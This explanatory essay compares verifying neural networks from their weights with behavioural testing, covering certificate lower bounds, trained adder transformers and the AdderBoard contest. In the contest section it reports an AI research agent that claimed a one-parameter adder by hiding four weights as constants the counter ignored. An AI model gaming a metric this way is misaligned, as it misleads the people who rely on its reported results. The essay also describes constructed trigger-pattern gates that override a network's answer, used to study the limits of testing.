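# Verifying what a neural network computes from its parameters, compared with testing its behaviour

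## What a test shows and what a check of the parameters shows

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones, and the resulting rule exists only as those numbers. Engineers can test whether a trained network does its job by running it on inputs they choose and scoring the outputs. They can also use the weights to try to prove a statement about every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has run.

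The usual way to check a neural network is to run it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as "behavioral snapshots", such as accuracies on fixed test sets and win rates against other models. Proving what a program does also has a long history, though mostly for programs that people wrote. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described machines that could learn and in 1949 proved, instruction by instruction, that a short program for the factorial function always stops with the right answer. The two fields then had almost no contact until recently.

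### Networks as functions

After training, the weights are constants, and the network is a mathematical function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. Albarghouthi represents it as a graph. Some nodes multiply their inputs by weights, add up the products and add a constant. Others apply a fixed nonlinear function to the result, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer is a row of nodes that take the previous row's outputs as inputs. Without the nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

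To process a sequence, such as text, a recurrent network applies the same layer once per item and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions. For a given position, an attention head computes a score for each position within its reach. It converts the scores x₁, …, xₙ into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax formula exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ). It then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions, so a high score for one position pulls the average towards that position's vector.

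Calling any of these networks correct requires a *specification*, which states precisely what output, or what property of the output, each input requires. The *domain* is the set of inputs that the claim of correctness covers. Albarghouthi writes specifications in the style of program proofs, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. One of his examples fixes an image c and requires the network to give the same label to c and to any image whose every pixel is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in c. A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition.

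That example specifies only part of what the network should do, which is unavoidable for images. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. But one can prove that it has some desirable property, such as stability under small changes of brightness. Addition, bracket matching and picking the larger of two numbers can each be completely specified in one line. Albarghouthi sides with those who think that writing the specification is harder than checking it.

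A *behavioural test* runs the network on chosen inputs and scores the outputs, without using the weights in any other way. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of such tests. *Exact verification* is a proof from the parameters that the network meets its specification on every input in the domain. A *certificate* records that proof in a form others can check.

### A network small enough to prove by hand

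Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, two ReLU units, and an output that adds the units together:

ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b).

The specification is that the output equals max(a, b), and the domain is all pairs of non-negative real numbers. There are infinitely many such pairs, but the proof needs only two cases. If a ≥ b, the first unit gives b and the second gives a − b, so their sum is a, which is max(a, b). If a < b, the first unit still gives b and the second gives 0, so their sum is b, which is again max(a, b).

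The check was short because of where the bends lie. Within the domain, the formula changes only along the line a = b, and both the network and the maximum are linear on each side of that line. Two linear functions of two variables that agree at three points not on one line agree everywhere. The four tests (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) put three such points on each side, if the line itself counts for both. They would therefore be enough to show whether the network computes the maximum throughout the domain, for someone who knew from the weights where the bends lie. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this use of structure for ordinary programs in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. He said that one studies the inside of a mechanism to conclude that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

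Suppose the sum also includes a third unit, ReLU(a − 1000). This unit contributes nothing for any a up to 1000, so the network still returns the maximum there. The four tests pass, and so would a billion tests with a between 0 and 1000. But the input (1001, 0) gives 0 + 1001 + 1 = 1002 instead of 1001, and the error grows with a. Someone reading the weights immediately sees the extra unit and the exact threshold where it switches on, and can write down a counterexample without running the network.

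Nobody can tell what a network with thousands of units computes just by reading its parameters, so a program, called the verifier, has to check it. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer. It can easily be sound without being complete. For example, if a and b are restricted to the range 0 to 10, the output of the correct two-unit network never exceeds 10. Interval analysis, a quick method that Albarghouthi covers, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. It puts ReLU(b) between 0 and 10, a − b between −10 and 10, ReLU(a − b) therefore between 0 and 10, and the sum between 0 and 20. These bounds are all true, so the method is sound and could certify that the output never exceeds 20. But it cannot decide whether the output can exceed 10, because the bounds don't record that the two units are never both large together.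 Splitting into the cases a ≥ b and a < b does decide it, but every ReLU can double the number of cases.

### What a run of passed tests supports

Tests have their own mathematics. Suppose a network errs on a fraction p of the inputs drawn from some distribution. The chance that N independent random tests all pass is then (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% upper bound on p after N passes and no failure, one asks which p would make such a clean run a 5% event. The answer is

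p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors know this as a rule of thumb. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no complications. After n operations without a disaster, they pointed out, the risk may still be as high as 3/n, and they recommended the shortcut for n above 30. (At n = 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%.)

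A network that adds two eight-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, has 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ possible inputs. If it passes 10,000 random tests, the bound on its error rate is about 0.0003. That is low enough for many purposes, but it still allows about 3 × 10¹² wrong sums. Random testing is not a practical way to rule these out, because lowering the bound below a single wrong input would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ tests, three times the number of possible inputs.

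The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. The same faulty maximum network has an error rate of exactly zero if a is spread evenly between 0 and 1000, and of one half if a is spread evenly between 0 and 2000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They wrote that a program's reliability depends on its environment, that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that no one at the time knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

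Their paper is one of two from 1993 that set out the limit for software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the same expression, (1 − p)ⁿ, for the probability of n inputs without a failure. Its example is a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Such a system needs a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one test copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. If the system handles ten inputs a second, its failure rate can be no higher than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the 3/N rule, showing this would take roughly 10¹⁵ passed tests in a row.

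Littlewood and Strigini reached their version with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer updates a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence comes in. An observer who begins in complete ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand. An observer can become much more confident than this only by starting with strong confidence, and they asked what could justify it. In their calculations, a good record of the development method helped a little, but not nearly enough to justify such confidence.

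Computers have become much faster since. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message still valid, though simulation had made far longer test runs feasible. In their view, the doubt then shifts to the test harness and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. The oracle is trivial for a network that adds numbers, but it may be the weakest part of the test for one that summarises documents.

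They also criticised proof, because a proof can contain a mistake and it applies to a formal description of a product, which may differ from the product in use. For neural networks, a typical mismatch is that the proof treats the arithmetic as exact while the running network rounds. In 2011 they also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

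### Running every input

Testing amounts to proof in one situation, when the domain is finite and someone runs the network on every input in it. The tests then form a proof by cases, with one case per input. Whether this is feasible depends on the size of the domain.

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* gives the standard example of a domain too large to test exhaustively, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, nearly the same number as the eight-digit sums above. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that sampling could never convincingly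 establish that the multiplier was correct, and that the only hope was to look inside it. His well-known remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none comes from this argument. The remark depends on there being too many inputs to test, so it is false on a small enough domain.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, limited their networks' inputs to a set small enough to test in full. The networks advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The five inputs, all continuous, are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard put a rounding step in front of the network that replaces each input with the nearest value on a grid of 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed. Only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs can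 then reach the network. Running all of them on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for a smaller network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. The check runs the same code that would run on the aircraft, so it also covers any rounding inside the network. They describe the result as exact, both complete and sound.

The proof applies to the network with the rounding step attached. The original network, given unrounded readings, could still behave incorrectly between grid points. Jia and Rinard defend using the network with rounding because advice taken from the nearest grid point had already proved effective in simulations.

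A complete run also gives exact counts, which need no confidence intervals, instead of estimates. The networks were supposed to imitate a large table of precomputed advice. On the grid, the larger network recommends the same action as the table 98.54% of the time and a different one at some 12,600 points. It therefore fails the specification "always agree with the table", but it may well satisfy a narrower safety property that constrains the advice in one kind of encounter. Any number of such properties can be checked together in the same run of 860,672 evaluations.

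At the larger network's speed, one core would need about 320 years to test 10¹⁶ inputs. That is less time than Dijkstra's multiplier would need, but still impractical for most purposes, although a thousand cores would finish in four months. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the work by a hundred. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) notes that testing the full domain is always enough to identify a function, and that how small a well-chosen set of inputs can be depends on which other functions the network might have computed.

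### Three claims that look alike

The sentence "the network has learned to find the maximum" can mean that the network was right on the inputs someone tried, that it is right on every input in a stated domain, or that it uses a procedure that finds maxima in general and would still work on a larger domain. Test scores measure the first. Running the network on every input in the domain, or proving the result, establishes the second. The third is a claim about the network's *mechanism*, the sequence of internal operations that turns an input into an output, and neither a perfect score nor a proof over the original domain is enough to establish it.

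The proof for the two-unit network assumed non-negative inputs. Two other small networks compute the same function on those inputs, but the three give different outputs when an input is negative.

| Input (a, b) | max(a, b) | ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, −5) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| (−5, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
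| (−5, −3) | −3 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

Only the network in the last column is right for all real numbers, because its first two units together return b whatever the sign of b. Tests with non-negative inputs cannot distinguish it from the other two, and neither can a proof about non-negative inputs, since that proof succeeds for all three. To distinguish it, one has to read the weights and then prove something about the larger domain. Exact verification uses a network's parameters, but the statement it proves usually concerns only inputs and outputs. Albarghouthi makes this point about the properties in his book, which do not specify how the network arrives at its answer.

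*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that add modulo p, where sums wrap round at p as hours do on a clock. One stores a table with a separate list of output scores for every pair of inputs, and the other applies a single shared rule to all pairs. The two systems' output probabilities are identical, but they respond differently to changes. Changing one stored entry leaves the others unchanged, while changing the shared rule shifts the answers to every pair together. The predictions can change in p²(p − 1) independent ways for the table and p − 1 for the rule, or 1,210 and 10 when p = 11. These counts depend on which parts of a system one allows to vary, so the predictions alone don't determine them.

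In the same paper, Lžičař compiled two differently organised programs into transformers that both detect a particular pair of adjacent symbols, and compared them on all 30 binary sequences of one to four symbols. They agreed at all 98 output positions. This test fully checks their behaviour on those sequences, but the two transformers still differ in their internal steps.

Compiled networks and hand-made examples are artificial, so they leave open whether training picks out a single natural mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Under a *counting* rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening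 ones. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. Li and colleagues removed all such strings from the million training examples, so each remaining string satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that also satisfied both rules or neither.

The next test used 1,000 strings on which the two rules disagree. One large group of models accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule would, and another group mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. Models with two or three layers could fall into either group, depending on the training settings and the random seed. A small third group accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. These models cannot have been following that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong and their scores were far too high for that. Li and colleagues suspect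 that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the finished model suppresses it on familiar inputs but not on others. If they are right, a network's behaviour outside its domain need not be an extension of the rule it follows inside it.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler, 2026) makes the general point that infinitely many data-generating processes agree, within a given tolerance, on any training window but diverge without limit beyond it, and that no criterion computed inside the window can reliably tell them apart. Telling them apart requires something else, whether an assumption built into the network or an inspection of its internals.

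Li and colleagues had partial success when they examined the models' internals. In some models, they found attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. This pattern was visible on ordinary strings alone, and models that had it usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But this correlation across models proves nothing about any single model. When the researchers disabled such heads, they found that some had been making the model less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads' presence predicted that it would.

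An explanation of a network's internals can have the same ambiguity it was meant to resolve. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A unit inside the model switches on for exactly these people and makes the model choose a masculine word. The unit may detect doctors, which would mean the model has a bias about professions, or it may detect men, which would be ordinary grammar. Every sentence in the training text fits both readings, so telling them apart requires a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor.

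## How many tests would show that a network recognises correct sums

The unit in the translation model had only two possible readings, so one well-chosen sentence could decide between them. A trained network could usually have learned any of many more rules. To show that it learned the right one, a tester needs enough examples to rule out all the others.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and two colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that developers of reasoning systems should aim for *exact learning* rather than a low average error. Exact learning is the computer scientist Dana Angluin's term for learning a rule so that it gives the right answer on every possible input. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution. But the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know what distribution its users will supply, so György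 and colleagues replace the average with the worst case over all inputs. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, one wrong answer then counts as total failure.

They illustrated the difficulty with two rules for comparing whole numbers of m bits each. Under one rule, the answer is yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and under the other, only if it is strictly larger. The rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 2ᵐ. With 20-bit numbers that is about one pair in a million, so 100,000 random examples have a 91% chance of containing no equal pair. György and colleagues proved that any learner given fewer than about half a million random examples fails on at least one of the two rules with a probability of at least a quarter. Someone who can choose the examples can tell the rules apart with a single equal pair,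 such as 7 and 7.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis studied the case where the tester may choose the tests. Their main example is a network that checks additions. It receives two n-bit numbers, a and b, and a proposed sum z of n + 1 bits. It must accept if z = a + b and reject otherwise.

### Certificates made of examples

Let f\* be a target function on a finite domain, and let H be a class of functions that the network might be computing. A tester picks some inputs and labels each with the value of f\*. These labelled examples form an *input-output certificate* for f\* in H if every function in H that agrees with all the labels also agrees with f\* on the whole domain. The *certificate size*, cert(f\*, H), is the number of examples in the smallest such certificate.

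The certificate size is a best case for testing because it assumes that someone who knows every function in H picks the examples. It also depends heavily on H. If H contains only the two comparison rules, the certificate size is 1. If H contains every function on the domain, then for each input some function is wrong only on that input, so the tests must cover the whole domain.

Any finite class H of functions contains at least one that a small number of examples can distinguish from all the others. To find one, choose an input on which the functions disagree, label it with the answer that fewer of them give, and discard the functions that give the other answer. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so repeating it leaves a single function after at most log₂|H| steps, rounded up. The chosen inputs and their labels are enough to identify that function. A class of a million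 functions therefore always contains one that 20 examples can identify.

Other targets can require many more examples. Suppose H contains 2ᵗ rivals of f\*, each of which errs on at least one input, and no two of which err on the same input. A labelled example eliminates a rival only if the rival gives the wrong answer on it, so each example eliminates at most one rival. With fewer than 2ᵗ examples, at least one rival survives, and it differs from f\* somewhere, so the examples are not an input-output certificate. Therefore cert(f\*, H) is at least 2ᵗ.

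Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call this the disjoint-disagreement principle. It holds however the examples are chosen, even if each one is chosen after seeing the result of the last. The remaining step is to show that realistic classes contain such rivals.

### One more gate

A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise, much like a unit in a neural network with a step in place of the ReLU. Two such gates are enough to recognise correct sums. Read a, b and z as whole numbers and let Δ = z − a − b, which always lies between −2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The first gate, q, outputs 1 if Δ ≥ 1. The output gate accepts if

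Δ − 2ⁿ⁺¹q ≥ 0.

If z is the correct sum, Δ and q are both 0 and the circuit accepts. If z is too small, Δ is negative and q is 0, so the circuit rejects. If z is too large, q is 1 and the subtraction makes the score negative, so the circuit rejects.

A third gate, which outputs 1 only when a equals a particular number π, can add 2ⁿ⁺¹ to the score. When a = π, the score is then positive and the circuit accepts any proposed sum. Nothing changes for any other a. Each of the 2ⁿ possible values of π gives a different faulty circuit, which is wrong only on inputs where a = π. By the principle, certifying the correct circuit against all circuits with three gates therefore takes at least 2ⁿ examples, which is 1,024 for 10-bit numbers and about 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers.

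The general theorem is stronger and applies to any function that a threshold circuit of depth at least 2 computes with s gates, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The function's certificate size against circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates is at least 2ᵗ for every t up to the length of the input. The extra gate detects a pattern in t chosen input bits, and a large weight on its output forces the wrong answer when the pattern appears. If the pattern covers the whole input, each rival circuit is wrong on exactly one input, so the only input-output certificate is the entire domain. For 10-bit addition, the domain contains 2³¹ triples, about 2.1 billion.

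Such targets can be much easier to certify when fewer gates are allowed. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show this with the function that accepts a string of bits if it contains exactly one 1 or consists entirely of 1s, which two gates can compute. For 20-bit strings, the unique smallest set of input-output examples that distinguishes it from every other function computable with at most two gates has 232 examples. If a third gate is allowed, the certificate must include all 1,048,576 strings.

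Exactly how many extra gates a rival needs depends on the kind of circuit. If gates can have only two inputs, detecting a long pattern takes many of them, and allowing k extra gates requires a certificate of size roughly 2 to the power k/4, up to the length of the input.

The transformer version keeps everything the original transformer computed and adds one attention head to the last layer and six coordinates to the vector that each position carries through the network. Four of these coordinates record whether the bit at that position belongs to the chosen pattern and, if so, whether it matches. The new head gives a score of 2 to mismatches, 1 to matches and 0 to positions outside the pattern, and averages over the positions with the highest score. It outputs 1 if every bit in the pattern matches, and 0 if there is even one mismatch, because a mismatch outranks all the matches. The last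 two coordinates carry copies of that result to the final step, which overrides the network's answer. Two copies are used because one could do no more than cancel an extreme score.

This theorem applies to an idealised transformer with a fixed input length, whose heads attend only to the top-scoring positions instead of using softmax. It establishes what the enlarged architecture can represent, but not how often training would produce it.

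### Allowing some mistakes

Perfection may be more than a user needs. Whether a tolerance helps depends on how one states it.

Suppose the user accepts a fixed number of mistakes. With inputs of L bits and a pattern of t bits, each rival can err on at least 2^(L−t−1) inputs, half of those that contain the pattern. If the accepted number is smaller than that, the same argument shows that the certificate size is still at least 2ᵗ. For 10-bit addition, L is 31, so with a 20-bit pattern each rival can err on at least 1,024 of the 2.1 billion inputs. A guarantee of at most 1,000 mistakes therefore still needs at least 2²⁰ examples, about a million, against circuits with one extra gate.

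It is much easier to certify that a network's error rate is below a fixed percentage. If every remaining rival errs on more than a fraction ε of the domain, there is some input on which at least a fraction ε of them err. Choosing such an input each time eliminates them all after about ln|H|/ε examples. For these classes, that number grows only polynomially with the length of the input, but it can still be large. For a network with 205,000 parameters of 32 bits each and a tolerance of 0.1%, the formula gives about 4.5 billion examples, more than twice the number of possible inputs for 10-bit addition.

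The guarantee is also weak, because a fixed error rate over an exponentially large domain allows exponentially many mistakes. For this task, even a small error rate may guarantee nothing useful. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counts 2²ⁿ inputs that a correct recogniser should accept, because each pair of n-bit numbers has a single sum. For 10-bit numbers, that is one input in 2,048, so a network that rejects everything is right on 99.95% of the domain and would satisfy an error tolerance of 0.1%.

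### What 450 trained transformers got wrong

The rivals so far were constructed deliberately. To see what training produces, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 transformers each for 8-, 10- and 12-bit numbers. Each network had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the networks also received the correct carries, column totals and sum bits, which gave them far more help than right-or-wrong labels alone. During testing, they received only a, b and z.

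Because almost all random triples are wrong by a wide margin, the researchers tested each pair of numbers with its correct sum and with every proposed sum that differs from it in one bit. They kept a network only if it made no mistakes on two fixed checks, one with pairs from the training data and one with separate validation pairs. Each check used 20,000 pairs, except the validation check at 8 bits, for which only 3,277 pairs were available. At 10 bits, a check of 20,000 pairs contains 240,000 examples. The researchers then tested the remaining networks on a test set built from a quarter of all pairs, held out from training and validation.

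| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that passed both checks | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Examples in the held-out test | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Networks with held-out errors | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors among those networks | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Most errors by any network | 2 | 29 | 292 |
| Fewest examples that expose all faulty networks | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The checks missed these faults because they rarely caused errors. By the 3/N rule, 240,000 passed tests at 10 bits can rule out only error rates above about 12 in a million. Even the worst of the ten faulty networks erred on only 9 in a million held-out examples.

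The faulty networks also made different errors. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks shared a held-out error, so exposing all ten takes ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty networks had no errors in common with one another. A tester who adds one network's mistake to the test suite therefore learns almost nothing about the next network.

Choosing the ten examples requires knowing where the errors are. A tester who draws at random from the 10-bit test set, without repeats, needs 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of finding an error in each of the ten networks. The number is so high mainly because one network made only one mistake, and a random sample must include 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of including that example. For a faulty network with the median number of errors, five, the same chance requires about 1.4 million examples, or 45% of the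 set.

Knowing something about addition helps a little in choosing what to test. The errors clustered in proposals that were correct or had one of their three highest bits wrong, and those bits can depend on carries from all the columns below. Restricting the 10-bit test to such proposals cuts it to a third of its size and keeps 65 of the 72 places where errors occurred. But at 12 bits, one faulty network had no errors in the restricted set, so the restricted test could not have exposed it.

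### Whether training produces such rivals

Most of the networks made no held-out errors: 149 of 150 at 8 bits, 140 at 10 bits and 106 at 12 bits. Unlike the constructed circuits, the faulty networks made a few scattered mistakes, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis don't suggest that any contained a trigger. The rise from 1 to 44 faulty networks may be partly due to the checks, which stayed at 20,000 pairs while the number of possible pairs grew 256-fold. With only three sizes and a fixed number of checked pairs, the experiment can't show how the number of tests needed grows as the numbers get longer, as the researchers acknowledge.

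The lower bound covers every function an architecture can represent, but training may reach only a small fraction of them, a question Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open. György and colleagues had already given a simple case where the learner matters. A maximum-margin classifier separates two groups of points with the boundary that stays as far as possible from both. For any linear rule on inputs of d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes the classifier learn the rule exactly. Comparing two 20-bit numbers is such a rule, so d is 40 and 82 well-chosen examples are enough, whereas every learner needs half a million random ones to tell "at least" from "more than". The same 82 examples would probably teach a multilayer neural network very little, as György and colleagues warn, because the set depends on the learner as well as the rule.

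An earlier paper by Back de Luca and Fountoulakis with George Giapitzakis, *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025), pursued this idea for addition itself. Its training data for adding two ℓ-bit numbers consist of 2ℓ templates. For 10-bit numbers, that is 20 templates, compared with about a million possible pairs of numbers. The analysis assumes a limit on how often templates conflict with one another, which binary addition satisfies.

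So a tester who knows how a network was trained may be justified in ignoring most of the rivals. But that confidence comes mostly from the theory of the training method rather than from the tests. The observer in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper likewise could reach high confidence only by starting with it. No such theory was available for the 450 transformers, and 55 of them were wrong.

### A contest with a 99% pass mark

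Public benchmarks for arithmetic require much less testing. AdderBoard, which Dimitris Papailiopoulos started in 2026, is a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. To qualify, a network must correctly add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs. The contest's test program also runs ten edge cases, such as sums with the longest possible carries.

There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, so a network that is right on 99% of them gets 10¹⁸ sums wrong. Some leaderboard entries score close to 99%. In April 2026, one was a trained network with 95 parameters and a score of 99.03%, or about 97 wrong answers in 10,000.

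The random pairs also include almost none of the hardest sums, in which a carry passes through many columns. A column passes a carry along if its two digits add up to 9, which has a probability of 10%, and starts one if they add up to 10 or more, which has a probability of 45%. A carry that starts in the last column and runs through the other nine, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, therefore occurs in about one random pair in 2 billion. In 10,000 random pairs, about three contain a carry that passes through four or more columns, and most likely none contains one that passes through six. A network that fails on every carry of that length could still answer all 10,000 correctly.

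The edge cases are there to catch such networks, but they count for little in the score. In the version of the contest hosted by the investment firm Paradigm, a network qualifies with 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010 (*About the Addition Competition*). It can fail all ten edge cases, make 100 other mistakes and still qualify.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that correctly added random binary numbers 100 times as long as its training examples. Researchers later found that it failed on long carries.

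Contestants know about the problem. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a 57-parameter network that got all 10,010 answers right. (Claude, the second author, is Anthropic's AI model.) Early in training, 80% of their examples were heavy in carries. All three runs of a slightly larger version learned to add with this recipe, compared with only about one run in ten with an earlier recipe that used fewer such examples. The change makes it more plausible that the final network handles long carries everywhere, though 10,010 correct answers don't prove it.

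AdderBoard separately ranks hand-coded networks, whose designers calculate the weights. Its rules describe such an entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights. The smallest in April 2026 had 10 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported one with 5, which an AI research agent designed in eight minutes for $1.05. These entries establish that correct weights exist, provided the designer's derivation is sound, which the 10,010 tests don't check. A trained network with the same architecture may still have different weights that produce occasional wrong sums.

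Even the contest's measure of size needed a better specification. In its next session, Ganesan's system reported an adder with a single parameter. It had written the other four weights into the program as constants, which the counter ignored. Under a stricter count, the total went back to 5.

### Knowing the weights

György and colleagues listed verification as an objection to their own proposal. They wrote that even checking a network that compares two m-bit numbers might require running it on all 2²ᵐ inputs, about a trillion for 20-bit numbers. They suggested formal verification as an alternative, perhaps building on research into how networks work internally.

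The theorems about input-output certificates do not limit verification from the weights. They concern the number of examples needed to find out which function in a large class the network computes. Someone with the weights already knows which function it is, and only has to calculate or prove whether it equals the target. A reader can find a counterexample to a faulty three-gate circuit directly from its weights, as with the faulty maximum network. For the correct two-gate circuit, the three cases of Δ prove that it is right on every input of any length n, without any tests. But for a network with 205,000 trained weights, the work saved on tests can be replaced by work on the proof.

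Knowing only a network's design can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The trained recognisers of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis first compute a score for each bit of the true sum, without access to the proposal z. They then compare each score with the corresponding bit of z to get a mismatch value, and combine these values with a formula whose result rises whenever any of them rises. Suppose such a network accepts the correct sum for some pair of numbers and rejects every proposal with one wrong bit. Then each bit's mismatch value must be higher when that bit is wrong. A proposal with several wrong bits therefore has a combined mismatch at least as high as one with a single wrong bit, so the network must reject it too.

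In exact arithmetic, then, n + 2 tests per pair cover all 2ⁿ⁺¹ proposals. At 10 bits, 12.6 million tests would show whether a network is right on all 2.1 billion inputs. The held-out test had already run a quarter of those tests on each 10-bit network, so a complete check would have needed only three times as many additional tests.

Papazov and colleagues extracted the rule from the weights. They trained small networks to add by working through a sum on a grid, reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving on. The training data were recordings of an expert program's reads, writes and moves, without its internal states. For binary addition, 25 recordings with numbers of at most three digits were enough. In one version of the network, the weights give probabilities for the next internal state and the next action. Taking the most probable option each time turns the network into an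 ordinary finite-state machine, small enough to analyse completely. Papazov and colleagues proved that this machine carries out schoolbook addition on numbers of any length. The trained network still works with probabilities, so to extend the proof to it, they had to assume that its internal values remain stable over long calculations, an assumption they support with experiments.

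## A transformer that counted correctly and still gave wrong answers

Papazov and colleagues needed their assumption because the machine they extracted was different from the trained network. One way to avoid this gap is to restrict a network during training so that it can be printed out as a program afterwards. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers this way in *Learning Transformer Programs*. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) then examined what such networks learn on nine small tasks in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*.

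In the histogram task, the network replaces each symbol in a list with the number of times that symbol occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. Lee and colleagues used lists of one to seven symbols drawn from 0 to 5, which makes 335,922 possible inputs. The task looked solved, because Friedman and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on it. In a reproduction, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reached 100% with the smallest network they tried and called the task "especially easy to learn".

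### Printing a network as Python

An ordinary transformer adds everything it computes at a position into one vector, where the results overlap and are hard to separate. A Transformer Program stores each result in a separate named variable. Each component reads a fixed set of variables and writes one new variable, without changing the old ones.

Attention heads come in two kinds. A categorical head copies a value from the nearest matching position. A table defines what matches by pairing each possible value at the current position with one value at other positions. A numerical head adds up a number over all the matching positions. If that number is 1 everywhere, the sum is a count.

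The feed-forward layers are small neural networks, but each reads only two variables, and each variable has few possible values. One can run the layer on every combination and record the results in a lookup table, which has 64 entries if both variables have eight values. Finally, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up learned weights for all the variables, and the program returns the answer with the highest score.

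Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes, but switching from reading one variable to reading another has no intermediate steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore let each choice be a blend of the options during training. Over 250 passes through the data, they lowered a setting called the temperature from 3 to 0.01, which pushed each blend towards a single option. They then kept only the most probable option for each choice and translated the result mechanically into Python.

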